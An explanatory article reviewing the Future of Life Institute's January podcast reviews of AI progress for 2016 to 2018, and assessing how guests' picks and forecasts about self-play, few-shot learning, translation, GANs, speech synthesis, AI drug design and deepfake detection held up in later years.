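# Ariel Conn's annual podcast reviews of AI progress, 2016 to 2018, and how their judgments aged

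## What were the January reviews, and who decided what counted as a breakthrough?

The January reviews are three podcast episodes in which Ariel Conn, of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), asked pairs of AI researchers what had mattered in their field during the previous calendar year. FLI, which works on the dangers of powerful technology, chiefly AI, nuclear weapons, biotechnology and climate change, published the episodes on 31 January of 2017, 2018 and 2019. All three came out before large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, came into wide public use. The guests' judgments can now be checked against roughly eight to ten years of later events.

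Conn introduced herself as FLI's director of media and communications in Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016* (2016). According to the biography in Future of Life Institute's *Ariel Conn*, she oversaw media and outreach from 2015 to 2019 and had a background in English, physics, geophysics, advertising and marketing. Kumar (2018), in *FLI June, 2018 Newsletter*, dated the start of her monthly podcast to July 2016. New episodes came out on the last business day of the month, which is why the reviews are dated 31 January. Conn was a science communicator, not an AI researcher, and in the reviews she mostly asked questions. Nearly every judgment in them belongs to a guest.

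### The episodes

In *Transcript*, Conn (2017) introduced Ian Goodfellow as a research scientist at OpenAI, lead author of a deep learning textbook, and inventor of the generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other to make lifelike images. Her other guest, Richard Mallah, was the Future of Life Institute's own director of AI projects. He returned a year later for the institute's *Top AI Breakthroughs and Challenges of 2017* (2018), alongside Chelsea Finn, a doctoral student who worked on robots that learn. Both guests on the institute's *AI Breakthroughs and Challenges in 2018 with David Krueger and Roman Yampolskiy* (2019) worked on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm.

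| Published | Year reviewed | Guests and their posts at the time | Main topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2017 | 2016 | Ian Goodfellow, research scientist, OpenAI; Richard Mallah, director of AI projects, FLI | The Go program AlphaGo; Google's machine translation; generated images, speech and molecules; attacks on image recognition; jobs |
| 31 January 2018 | 2017 | Richard Mallah, as before; Chelsea Finn, PhD candidate, University of California, Berkeley | The board-game program AlphaZero; translation without matched texts; learning from few examples; safety papers; fake video; fairness |
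| 31 January 2019 | 2018 | David Krueger, PhD candidate, Mila, University of Montreal; Roman Yampolskiy, professor, University of Louisville | AlphaStar (a video-game player) and AlphaFold (protein shapes); robot dexterity; generated images and deepfakes; scaling up; the telephone assistant Google Duplex; European data law |

Five people filled the six guest spots, with Mallah appearing twice. Three of the five worked on AI safety, a much larger share than among AI researchers generally in those years.

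FLI also released a review episode every December, which is easy to confuse with the January one. The December reviews are as much about FLI as about AI. The 2016 episode covers AI safety papers and a campaign that helped Cambridge, Massachusetts, divest its $1 billion portfolio from companies that make nuclear weapons. *Beneficial AI and Existential Hope in 2018* (2017) covers a set of AI principles from FLI's conference at Asilomar, California, and an award honouring Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who prevented the launch of a nuclear weapon. For *Existential Hope in 2019 and Beyond* (2018), Conn interviewed six people, four of them from outside FLI, about what sort of future is worth hoping for. Lucas Perry, not Conn, hosted *FLI Podcast* (2019).

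There seems to have been no January review of 2019. Future of Life Institute's *Content sequence*, the podcast's episode list, includes no AI retrospective in January 2020 or January 2021. The episode of 31 January 2020 is a conversation with the physicist and FLI co-founder Anthony Aguirre about identity and the nature of reality. Conn had handed over the podcast by then. In *FLI October, 2019 Newsletter*, Kumar (2019) thanked her on 1 November 2019 for several years of hosting and announced that she was leaving her role and passing the series to Perry. Perry had already hosted the October episode, while Conn was presenting *Not Cool*, a separate series on climate change. Kumar gave no final date and did not mention the January reviews. The reviews likely ended because the host changed, but this is a guess based on the dates.

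### Who chose the topics

In the first review, Conn decided what counted as a breakthrough. After some history of the field, she introduced 2016 with two events that had made headlines: AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol in March and Google's new translation system in November. After a long discussion of both, she asked what else had happened. Mallah and Goodfellow then raised two subjects that had not been on the front pages. Mallah brought up one-shot learning, in which a system learns a new category from a single example, and Goodfellow brought up the security of machine learning, meaning the ways an attacker can trick a system into a wrong answer.

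A year later, Conn told listeners that she would normally write the questions herself, but that Mallah and Finn had picked the subjects this time, and she quoted from their emails suggesting them. She warned that most of their choices were technical advances that the general press might find less exciting, with AlphaZero the one exception. Guests also chose the advances for the third review. In its show notes, the Future of Life Institute describes Krueger and Yampolskiy sharing their own lists of the most promising ones.

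Both methods are biased. Headlines favour events with an opponent and a final score. Researchers' lists favour their own work, and the transcripts contain many examples. Goodfellow explained GANs at length, described OpenAI's Universe platform (software that lets one program practise on many computer games) and cited a paper he had written with colleagues at Google Brain. Finn listed learning from few examples, which she was working on. Mallah's hope for 2018 was FLI's new grants programme. The guests were open about these connections, and specialists are often the best judges of their own field, but their excitement is weaker evidence of importance when the work is their own.

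The editors had a say too. FLI's Tucker Davey edited the second review. Ian Rusconi, who produced the podcast in 2019, said in that year's December review that editing could cut a recorded conversation by as much as half. It is unclear whether anyone cut the January reviews that much.

### The machine learning behind the conversations

Nearly everything the guests discussed relies on neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and what it does depends on the strengths of the connections, which are numbers. The brain inspired the design, but nobody intends it as a copy. Goodfellow explained to Conn that each unit responds to some pattern in its input, and that a long chain of units can respond to complicated patterns, such as a particular celebrity's face. A "deep" network has a long chain. Goodfellow compared a shallow network to a very short computer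 program, which is limited in what it can do.

Training sets the connection strengths, and for this Goodfellow used the image of a walk into a valley. Treat the current settings of the network as a position on a map, and the height of the ground as how badly the network is doing. Find the direction in which the ground falls most steeply, take a small step that way, and repeat until you reach the bottom. The method is called gradient descent, and in symbols one step is

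new *w* = old *w* − (step size) × (slope at old *w*)

where *w* stands for a connection strength. Take a toy network with a single strength and an error of (*w* − 3)², so that the valley floor lies at *w* = 3. Start at *w* = 0, where the error is 9 and the slope is −6. With a step size of 0.1, *w* moves to 0.6 and the error falls to 5.76. The next step takes *w* to 1.08 and the error to about 3.69. The steps shrink as the ground levels out.

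A real network has millions of connection strengths or more, and the hard part is working out which way to change all of them at once to reduce the error. Backpropagation does this by applying the rules of calculus backwards through the network, from the error at the output to each connection in turn. Goodfellow dated the first serious tests of backpropagation to the 1980s, and gradient descent to the 1840s at the latest.

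What counts as an error depends on whether the data is labelled. In labelled data, people have attached the right answer to every example. Goodfellow had worked on a Google system that read house numbers from photographs, and it needed more than 10 million labelled images to match human accuracy, whereas a child learns to read numbers from a few examples. Unlabelled data has no such answers, and Mallah pointed out that the objects in a house don't have sticky notes identifying them. Learning structure from unlabelled data is called unsupervised learning. A common method is to hide part of the data, such as a word in a sentence, and train the network to predict it.

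Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The system acts, receives a score called the reward, and adjusts itself to score higher next time. The rule that assigns the score, called the reward function, defines what the system is trained to do. For a game, the rule is easy to write because it can reward winning. Finn's example of a hard case, in the Future of Life Institute transcript, was a robot that has to set a table. The real world provides no score for that, so somebody has to write the rule or find a substitute for it.

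Finn used "unsupervised learning" more loosely than most researchers would. She described AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, as a step towards unsupervised learning because no human expert had supplied any moves. But AlphaZero was rewarded according to the result of each game, so it would ordinarily be called reinforcement learning. The difference matters for forecasts because progress in one did not have to mean progress in the other.

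### The word "breakthrough"

Conn said in the first review that 2014 and 2015 had seemed unusually busy for AI, and wondered whether this was only because she had become interested in it then. Mallah thought progress had been fairly constant and mostly out of sight. He said the public tends to see a breakthrough "only when something beats a human" or when another milestone is reported outside the field. Results can look revolutionary even when the methods behind them improved gradually.

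Goodfellow's history of the field supports much of this. He considered 2012 the landmark year because a University of Toronto team won ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs. He recalled that the winners had half the error rate of the runners-up. The contest's figures, 15.3 per cent against 26.2, put it nearer three-fifths, which is still a very large margin. The team built on older techniques. Kunihiko Fukushima had designed the basic type of network in the early 1980s, and Yann LeCun later trained it with backpropagation, but for decades researchers lacked enough computing power and data. Self-play has a similar history, since Arthur Samuel had a program playing checkers against itself by 1959.

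In 2006, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues trained a network three layers deep without the special restrictions on its wiring that earlier deep networks had needed. Goodfellow called the result a revolution "maybe more based on people's expectations of what was possible" than on the technology, and compared it to the first four-minute mile, after which other runners managed the same. Researchers later dropped most of the techniques from the years that followed, and he said the deep networks of 2017 looked more like those of the 1980s than those of 2011.

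So the same word covers a new idea, a demonstration that changes what researchers believe, and a public event, and these can be decades apart. A review of a single year will mostly cover the last two. I think milestones are more than publicity, because in Goodfellow's own example the specialists needed one as much as the public did. Before 2012, LeCun was writing to conference organisers to complain about how hard it was to publish this kind of work, and after the contest nearly the whole of computer vision took it up.

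The third review discussed the word "breakthrough" itself, although the Future of Life Institute (FLI) billed the episode as its annual "AI breakthroughs" podcast. According to FLI's show notes, the conversation covered why talk of breakthroughs can mislead and why 2018 may have brought more progress than it seemed to. Kumar (2019), in *FLI January, 2019 Newsletter*, described it in the same terms. Neither text gives the reasoning or attributes the point to Krueger or Yampolskiy. Mallah's remark from two years earlier suggests how the two ideas may be connected, since people who count only milestones will think little happened in a year of steady improvement.

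### Picks, forecasts and remedies

The guests made three kinds of judgment, and it would be unfair to grade them all the same way. Some were about importance, as when Finn singled out learning from few examples. The test for these is what later work grew out of the pick. A few years of neglect doesn't settle whether a pick was important, given how long it took for Fukushima's network to be recognized.

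Others were forecasts, and a forecast often includes a method as well as a result. WaveNet, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, produced realistic speech but, as Goodfellow remembered it, needed two minutes of computing for each second of sound. He told Conn that within a year or two other models would probably generate the sound all at once, fast enough for conversation, and he suggested GANs or variational autoencoders (another kind of generating network) as ways to do it. Whether fast speech arrived and whether either method produced it are separate questions, since a guest can be right about the result and wrong about the method. The method would have mattered a good deal to anyone choosing what to study in 2017.

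Many of the forecasts are too vague to be proven wrong, because the guests gave few dates and no probabilities. In the Future of Life Institute's December 2017 review, Aguirre said that asking when really powerful AI will appear requires first deciding what "powerful" and "appear" mean. A guest who said only that something would come "in future years" deserves less credit when it arrives than one who correctly predicted the date.

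Remedies are proposals for what somebody should do. Goodfellow, for example, thought social networks might put warning labels on links to sites known for fake news. Judging a remedy means asking whether anyone tried it, whether it worked, and how firmly the guest held it. Finn said she had not given much thought to her own suggestion for dealing with fake video. The show notes for the 2018 review record subjects and publications but no forecasts or remedies, which leaves only the choice of subjects to judge.

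## Which advances in learning did the guests pick, and what became of them?

The guests discussed a game-playing program from DeepMind in every January review, beginning with AlphaGo. Goodfellow explained to Conn why Go had been so hard for computers. A Go player can choose from hundreds of moves, compared with about thirty in chess, and Go games last longer, so no computer can simulate enough continuations to see how a game will turn out. A Go program therefore has to judge a position without playing it to the end.

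### Self-play

AlphaGo used two neural networks, as Mallah explained to Conn (2017) in *AI Breakthroughs with Ian Goodfellow and Richard Mallah*. The policy network proposed moves worth examining, and the value network estimated the probability of winning from a given position. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then tried thousands of continuations, partly at random. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to predict the moves of human experts, then had it improve by playing against itself.

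*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which learned without human games. The program started with the rules and random connection strengths. For any position, a single network produced a probability *p* for each move and a value *v*, its estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training repeated four steps.

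1. The search runs many simulated lines of play from the current position. It favours moves to which the network gives a high probability, moves that have led to good values, and moves it has seldom tried.
2. The program counts how often the search tried each move and turns the counts into new probabilities, π. It uses these to choose the move it plays.
3. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends with a result *z*, which is −1, 0 or +1.
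4. Gradient descent adjusts the network to bring *v* closer to *z* and *p* closer to π.

The quantity to reduce is

error = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + a small penalty on large connection strengths

Suppose the network valued a position at 0.2 and the player went on to win. The first term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. Suppose also that there were two legal moves, to which the network gave probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, while the search, after looking ahead, gave 0.7 and 0.3. The second term is then 0.79, and would drop to 0.61 if the network matched the search. With training, the network learns to give immediately the answer that used to take many simulations, and the next search begins from a better guess. Mallah compared this cycle to capability amplification, an idea from AI safety research.

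AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, but the training used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games and 64 more to train the network. In a 100-game match, it won 28 games and drew 72, examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. DeepMind trained separate copies for chess, shogi and Go, but all three had the same design. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that a general method could also be a strong one.

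In the Future of Life Institute transcript, Finn drew a broader lesson from AlphaZero. It had beaten the original AlphaGo after DeepMind removed the human expertise, which suggested to her that removing human input elsewhere might give "better and more capable artificial intelligence systems". She was right to qualify this with a "maybe", because AlphaZero differed from AlphaGo in other ways, such as having one network instead of two, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the human games. DeepMind went back to human players for AlphaStar, which learned the video game StarCraft II from recorded matches before it played against copies of itself.

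Language models have since put Finn's idea to a much larger test. A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, a stage called pretraining. Developers then refine it, often with worked solutions for it to imitate and with reinforcement learning. At the Chinese company DeepSeek, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, skipped the worked solutions for a model called R1-Zero. Their reason was close to Finn's, since they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, simple rules checked the final result, and training made an answer more or less likely according to

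advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) ÷ their standard deviation

If four of sixteen answers are right and score 1 while the rest score 0, each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training.

DeepSeek then built a second model, R1, adding example conversations and training on preferences. R1-Zero did better than R1 on graduate-level science questions (75.8 per cent against 71.5) and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (88.1 against 78.8). But it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer, and on ArenaHard, which measures how well a model handles users' requests, it scored 53.6 to R1's 92.3. Finn's inference holds up well where a program can check the answer, but for writing, which has no reliable check, Guo and colleagues still relied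 on human annotation.

R1-Zero also did not start from nothing, because its base model had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages and e-books, including a great deal of mathematics and code. DeepSeek's researchers credited this pretraining with supplying the plausible solutions from which reinforcement learning could select. Pretraining needs no labels, so in the strict sense it is unsupervised learning, which Mallah named in the first review as something to watch in 2017. Unsupervised learning has aged better as a pick than self-play from nothing, and it succeeded by using far more human material than anyone had used before.

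*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, September 2026) is the closest attempt at an AlphaZero for language. One randomly initialised network writes small computer programs, and another learns to predict their output. The first network is rewarded when the output matches the direction in which the second has recently been improving. Rewarding difficulty alone would not work, because random bytes are as hard to predict as possible but contain nothing to learn. With more computing, the second network steadily improved at predicting real text, images, speech and music, although it had never trained on any of them. Cowsik and colleagues present this as a first proof of concept, and they did use some natural data to choose their settings. Widely used language models still start from human text.

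### Robots

Conn asked how a program like AlphaZero could move from a world with strict rules to a messier one. Finn replied that a computer can simulate a game perfectly, which gives the program many lifetimes of practice, but that nobody knew how to simulate the complex physics of the real world. Roboticists have only as much practice data as their robots can collect, and a robot's mistakes can be expensive or dangerous. Mallah was slightly more hopeful. He saw intermediate steps between Go and the real world, such as games with hidden information or chance.

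Two robot systems on the Future of Life Institute's 2018 list dealt with this problem in opposite ways. OpenAI trained Dactyl, a robot hand, in simulation, and randomly varied the simulated physics so that the real world would be like one more variation. Google's QT-Opt learned to grasp objects from hundreds of thousands of attempts by real robots. Finn was right about physics, but Dactyl showed that robots can learn some skills in an inaccurate simulation.

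Finn later co-founded Physical Intelligence, which develops general-purpose models for robots. Its first model, π0 (2024), was built on a network already trained on images and text, then trained on data from several kinds of robot. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. This was a proof of concept for one kind of job. Finn had said robotics had "a long way to go" before it was useful for a range of complex tasks. She gave no date, so her claim is hard to test, but her caution looks sound, because nearly nine years later companies were still announcing single factory jobs as news.

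### Learning from a few examples

Finn's own answer to the shortage of robot data was meta-learning, which she explained with the example of a Segway. If someone points one out to you in the street, you can recognise the next one you see, because you have spent your life learning to recognise objects. A meta-learning system gets comparable experience from a large collection of small tasks. In each task, it sees a handful of labelled examples and then classifies new ones. Training rewards it for classifying the new ones correctly, so it gets better at learning new tasks. Finn told Conn that robots could already handle an unfamiliar object after one human demonstration.

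Goodfellow had hoped for something similar a year earlier. He told Conn that only very large companies could compete in AI, partly because only they had the data. Once machines could learn from a few examples, he said, gigantic data sets would no longer be necessary for acceptable performance, and AI would become "more democratic". He added that a big data set might still bring some advantage.

Machines did learn to learn from a few examples, but the ability came from training on very large data sets. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* described OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. A user could write a few solved examples into the prompt, the text that the model continues, and the model would apply the pattern to a new case without any change to its connection strengths. Nobody had trained it on a curriculum of small tasks. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy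 — AGI is still a decade away* that models acquire this ability in pretraining because the internet contains so many patterns to complete. He thought the network might run something like a small gradient descent when it reads the examples. If so, this is very nearly meta-learning in Finn's sense, and she picked the right ability, though the field achieved it with a different training method.

By 2025 even the few examples were unnecessary. Guo and colleagues found that putting solved examples in the prompt consistently made R1 perform worse, and they advised users to just describe the problem.

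Goodfellow's democratic hope came true for people who use AI but not for those who build it. Someone who wants a program to sort letters of complaint no longer has to collect a million labelled letters. Developers, however, need more resources than before, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in training costs at 3.5 times a year. Models whose weights anyone can download narrow the gap somewhat, although training them also takes a great deal of money. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) placed the best of these models six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities.

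### Agents for any game, and for the browser

In January 2017 Goodfellow also described Universe, one of OpenAI's largest projects. OpenAI had announced it on 5 December 2016, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's OpenAI unveils new virtual playground to train computers*. Universe let a program use a computer as a person does, through the pixels on the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. The first release included over 1,000 environments, but only a few hundred supplied a reward, according to the project's code page, OpenAI's *Universe*. The environments ran in real time, so a program couldn't stop to compute.

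OpenAI wanted a single agent that could use its experience "to quickly master unfamiliar, difficult environments", according to the announcement quoted in bit-tech's *OpenAI launches Universe training platform*. Goodfellow told Conn that over the next year his colleagues hoped to build agents that could play any racing game after trying a few, do the same with platform games, and learn to use a web browser.

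Universe failed, and OpenAI abandoned it for *Gym Retro*, which offers about 1,000 classic video games and has itself been archived since 29 May 2026. Karpathy, whose part of Universe was an agent for operating web pages, told Patel that the attempt had been "way too early". An agent that clicks and types at random almost never earns a reward, so it has nothing to learn from. He said the agents lacked the knowledge that a network gets from pretraining, and that developers now build computer-using agents on language models. In October 2025 he still thought those agents couldn't use a computer well enough to replace an employee.

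AI programs have since improved quickly at unfamiliar games. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a program can work out what to do in new game-like environments, so it is a fair measure of what OpenAI had wanted from Universe. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the environments and leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent on the standard one, according to the ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Some of the success is therefore due to the software around the model. Even going by the lower score, the kind of agent Goodfellow described now exists, about nine years later than he hoped.

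His reason for optimism was better than his timetable. Based on Google's new translation system, he expected a single system that did many things to get better at all of them.

### Translation, and the Transformer

Google's 2016 translation system turned a sentence into a pattern of activity in a neural network, then turned that pattern into a sentence in another language. Goodfellow said that an idea produced almost the same pattern whichever language expressed it, and he called this shared representation an "Interlingua". A network that had learned to translate between English and Japanese and between English and Korean could then translate Japanese into Korean without having seen a Japanese sentence paired with its Korean translation. He said the system had closed slightly more than half of the gap in scores between older, hand-designed software and humans.

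Mallah based one of the better forecasts in the reviews on this. He told Conn that once researchers combined such a representation with structured information about the world, it could drive all kinds of language tasks, including chatbots much more intelligent than the existing ones. Such chatbots were later built, but most of their information about the world came from ordinary text, without the need for a structured database.

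A year later Mallah picked a method that translates words without using any translated texts. A program makes a map of each language, placing words that occur in similar contexts near each other. Because people talk about much the same things everywhere, the maps have similar shapes, and the program looks for a way to rotate one onto the other. In a toy example with two dimensions, the English map has *cat* at (1, 0) and *dog* at (0.9, 0.4), and the French map has *chat* at (0, 1) and *chien* at (−0.4, 0.9). A quarter turn moves both English words onto their French counterparts, and the same turn will translate other words. Real maps have hundreds of dimensions and fit less neatly, but he reported that in some cases the method beat systems trained on matched texts.

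Neither guest mentioned the Transformer, the most important translation system of 2017. Researchers at Google introduced it that June in "Attention Is All You Need", and nearly all large language models now rely on its network design. Earlier translation networks mostly worked through a sentence word by word. A Transformer processes all the words of its input together, and uses a mechanism called attention to calculate how much each word should affect how it processes every other. In "the cup fell off the shelf and it broke", *cup* can get a high weight when the network processes *it*. The work divides easily among many chips. According to OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, the Transformer surpassed a leading translation network from three years earlier with 61 times less training computation.

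Missing the Transformer in 2017 was normal, although an expert could have spotted it by December. For Axios' *The biggest AI stories of 2017*, nine people named the year's most important AI story. Geoffrey Hinton, the Toronto researcher from the history Goodfellow told, included translation "that uses attention" among his three most impressive advances, but he thought 2017 had produced no breakthrough as spectacular as AlphaGo. None of the other eight mentioned attention-based translation, and two of them chose a poker program.

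Hinton's list also included neural architecture search, in which one neural network designs others, and the January guests agreed with him on this one. Goodfellow and Mallah had praised automated design in the first review, where Mallah said it already beat human designs for certain problems, and Finn brought it up in the second as a branch of meta-learning. The method needed a lot of computation. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 OpenAI analysis better known as "AI and Compute", estimated that one such search took 22 to 31 petaflop/s-days, where a petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second kept up for a day. The Transformer, which people designed and which came to dominate the field, took 0.089, around a three-hundredth as much.

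### The list for 2018

"Attention Is All You Need" appears among the publications in the Future of Life Institute's notes for the third review, a year and a half after it came out. The notes do not list two Transformers from 2018: OpenAI's GPT, which learned by predicting the next word, and Google's BERT, which learned by filling in missing words. Krueger and Yampolskiy may have talked about them anyway, since show notes are often incomplete. Another podcast episode, Practical AI's *2018 in review and bold predictions for 2019* (2019), came out on 14 January, seventeen days before the FLI episode, and its notes include both BERT and ELMo, an earlier language model. Its list is long and also covers facial recognition and Cambridge Analytica, so it is evidence that people in the field were talking about BERT, but not that anyone foresaw what would follow.

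Krueger and Yampolskiy picked AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and that choice now looks excellent. AlphaFold's developers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and by 2026 Epoch AI was using the program as the standard example of a specialised AI tool in biology.

"AI and Compute" was just as good a choice. OpenAI had found that the computing used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, roughly a tenfold increase each year. Many readers doubted that this could last. *On AI and Compute*, a blog post from March 2019, reported researcher Ryan Carey's argument that the growth came mainly from higher spending, and concluded that even companies the size of Google could keep it up for at most about two and a half years.

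The doubters were right about the rate. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) examined 123 systems, compared with OpenAI's 15, and found that compute had doubled about every six months since 2010, or about every ten months for the largest models. They also cited a finding that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, had in 2017. But compute kept growing. According to Epoch AI's figure, updated in November 2026, compute for leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months and increasing about 10,000 times in total.

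## Were they right about generated media, biased systems and lost jobs?

More computing power also improved the programs that make pictures and sound. In January 2018 Mallah attributed the past year's progress in generative adversarial networks (GANs) to new designs and "simply more horsepower". GANs came up in all three January reviews.

### How a GAN trains, and what replaced it

Goodfellow described his invention to Conn as a game between two networks. The generator makes images, and the discriminator, which he compared to an art critic, tries to tell them from real ones. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), the original paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, divides each round of training into four steps.

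1. The generator, G, turns lists of random numbers, *z*, into images, G(*z*).
2. The discriminator, D, receives these images and an equal number of real ones, *x*. For each image it gives a probability that the image is real.
3. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the average of log D(*x*) + log(1 − D(G(*z*))).
4. Training then adjusts the generator to lower the same quantity.

If the discriminator gives a real photograph 0.9 and a generated one 0.2, the quantity is −0.33. If the generator improves until its picture gets 0.6, the quantity drops to −1.02. In the ideal outcome, the generated images have the same statistics as the real ones, the discriminator can do no better than give every image 0.5, and the quantity settles at −1.39. The generator never receives a real photograph and learns only from the discriminator's ratings.

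Mallah recalled that in 2015 pictures generated from written descriptions were fuzzy, at 16 by 16 or perhaps 32 by 32 pixels. By 2016 they were crisp and, he thought, 256 by 256, which is at least 64 times as many pixels. The publications listed for the third review include Nvidia's paper on StyleGAN, which made faces at 1,024 by 1,024.

*Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) credits GANs with first making text-to-image programs possible and with leading the field for a long time. Diffusion models then replaced them for most image generation. Developers train a diffusion model by adding noise to real images and having a network learn to predict the noise. To make a picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. This is slower than a GAN's single pass, but a diffusion model has no second network to keep in balance, and GANs tended to produce only a few kinds of image.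 In 2021 OpenAI researchers published *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, and the popular image generators of 2022 used diffusion. Some later systems build pictures piece by piece with a Transformer, much as a language model builds a sentence.

The guests were right that image generation would matter, but GANs were not the method that brought it to the public. Goodfellow had pointed out to Conn that other kinds of generative model existed. Finn expected GANs to spread to speech, language and behaviour. They did become common in speech programs, but language models became the main way to generate text.

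### Speech in a single pass

Goodfellow recalled that WaveNet needed two minutes to generate each second of speech. It was slow because it computed the sound wave one value at a time, and each value depended on the ones before it. His most precise forecast was that within a year or two another model would produce the whole wave at once.

Eight months later, on 4 October 2017, van den Oord and Walters (2017) announced in *WaveNet launches in the Google Assistant* that an updated WaveNet was providing the assistant's voices in US English and Japanese. That November, van den Oord, Li and colleagues (2017) gave the technical details in *Parallel WaveNet*. In their tests, the original program made 172 values a second. Speech of the quality they wanted has 24,000 values a second, so each second of speech took about 140 seconds to make, close to Goodfellow's two minutes. The new program made more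 than 500,000 values a second, over 20 times faster than real time.

Other sources give different speeds for the original WaveNet. DeepMind said the new version took 50 milliseconds to generate one second of speech and was 1,000 times faster, which implies that the original took 50 seconds. According to a later history from Google DeepMind, early versions took hours. Differences in hardware and version probably explain the gap. By any of these figures, WaveNet was much too slow for conversation when Goodfellow spoke.

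He was less accurate about the method. He had suggested GANs or variational autoencoders, and DeepMind used distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. The teacher was a finished WaveNet. The student started from random noise for every moment of the recording and reshaped all of it together, in up to four passes. A WaveNet is slow to generate sound but quick to rate a finished recording, because all the earlier values are already there. Training reduced

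difference = H(student, teacher) − H(student)

The first term is large when the student makes sounds to which the teacher gives a low probability. The second term measures how varied the student's output is, and subtracting it keeps the student from making only the most likely sound. An extra penalty kept the power in each frequency range close to that of human speech, because otherwise the student's output could sound like whispering.

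Goodfellow was nearly right. Van den Oord and colleagues compared the student to a GAN's generator and the teacher to its discriminator, except that their teacher stayed fixed and the student was not trained to fool it. The student's design also came from earlier research on variational autoencoders. From 2019, other researchers trained GANs to produce speech in one pass. Following Goodfellow's advice in 2017 would have led to useful work, but not to the first system that succeeded.

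### Drugs designed by AI

Goodfellow's hope for medicine was much vaguer. He told Conn that the programs of 2016 could only produce molecules resembling those in their training data. He thought that "in future years" networks would design new things that outperformed the examples, and he ended the episode hoping for "superhuman drug design". He had met two researchers from Insilico Medicine, which was using GANs to propose molecules.

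Insilico's drug rentosertib is now in late-stage trials for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, AI picked the protein TNIK as the target and then generated a molecule to block it. Getting from the choice of protein to a candidate drug took about 18 months. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the program generating molecules with one part that could bond to a particular part of the protein and another shaped to fill a deep pocket. Designing molecules this way is much closer to what Goodfellow wanted than making more of the same.

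In a trial in China, 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, along with their usual medicines. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can blow out after a deep breath, rose by 98.4 millilitres in patients taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 in those on placebo. This is promising because the disease normally makes the figure fall. But each group had only about 18 patients, so a few unusual cases could account for much of the difference, and the trial was mainly meant to check safety. Side effects included liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium.

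On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received a dose in a phase III trial, a large test that regulators usually want before they approve a drug. The company calls it the world's first phase III trial of a drug developed with generative AI. If so, no such drug had passed phase III almost ten years after the podcast. Goodfellow was right about the direction, but "superhuman" is still unproven, because a fast start doesn't make a drug better than those chemists design without AI.

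### Fakes and how to stop them

Programs that generate realistic pictures and voices can also fake events. At the end of the first review, Mallah said that automatic detection of fake news, audio, images and video would be important in 2017. He mentioned an Adobe demonstration in which a user typed a sentence and heard it in a chosen person's voice. He said some researchers were working on detection but more were needed. He wasn't sure that existing technology could recognise a fake news article from its text.

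Goodfellow replied that it might not have to. A spam filter uses clues that tend to accompany messages people mark as spam, such as who sent them, without understanding the email or reasoning about whether you want the product. Social networks could likewise put warnings on links to sites known for fake news, and better policies could do a lot without any advance in AI.

A year later, in the Future of Life Institute transcript, Finn raised the problem again as a danger of GANs. She thought fakes might be detectable but that people might believe them anyway. Conn called this "some of the scariest stuff I've seen", because a single fake video could set off a chain of other problems. Finn suggested that media sites, including social networks, try to detect fakes and block them or add a warning. She also said "we don't have a solution to the problem yet".

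Detection is still unreliable. *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a 2025 study, tested detectors on fakes that had circulated on the internet in 2024. On a standard accuracy measure, the best openly available detectors scored 50 per cent lower for video than on older test sets, 48 per cent lower for audio and 45 per cent lower for images. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. Detection may well remain unreliable, because a detector does the same job as the discriminator in a GAN. Anyone who can run a detector can, in principle, train a generator against it.

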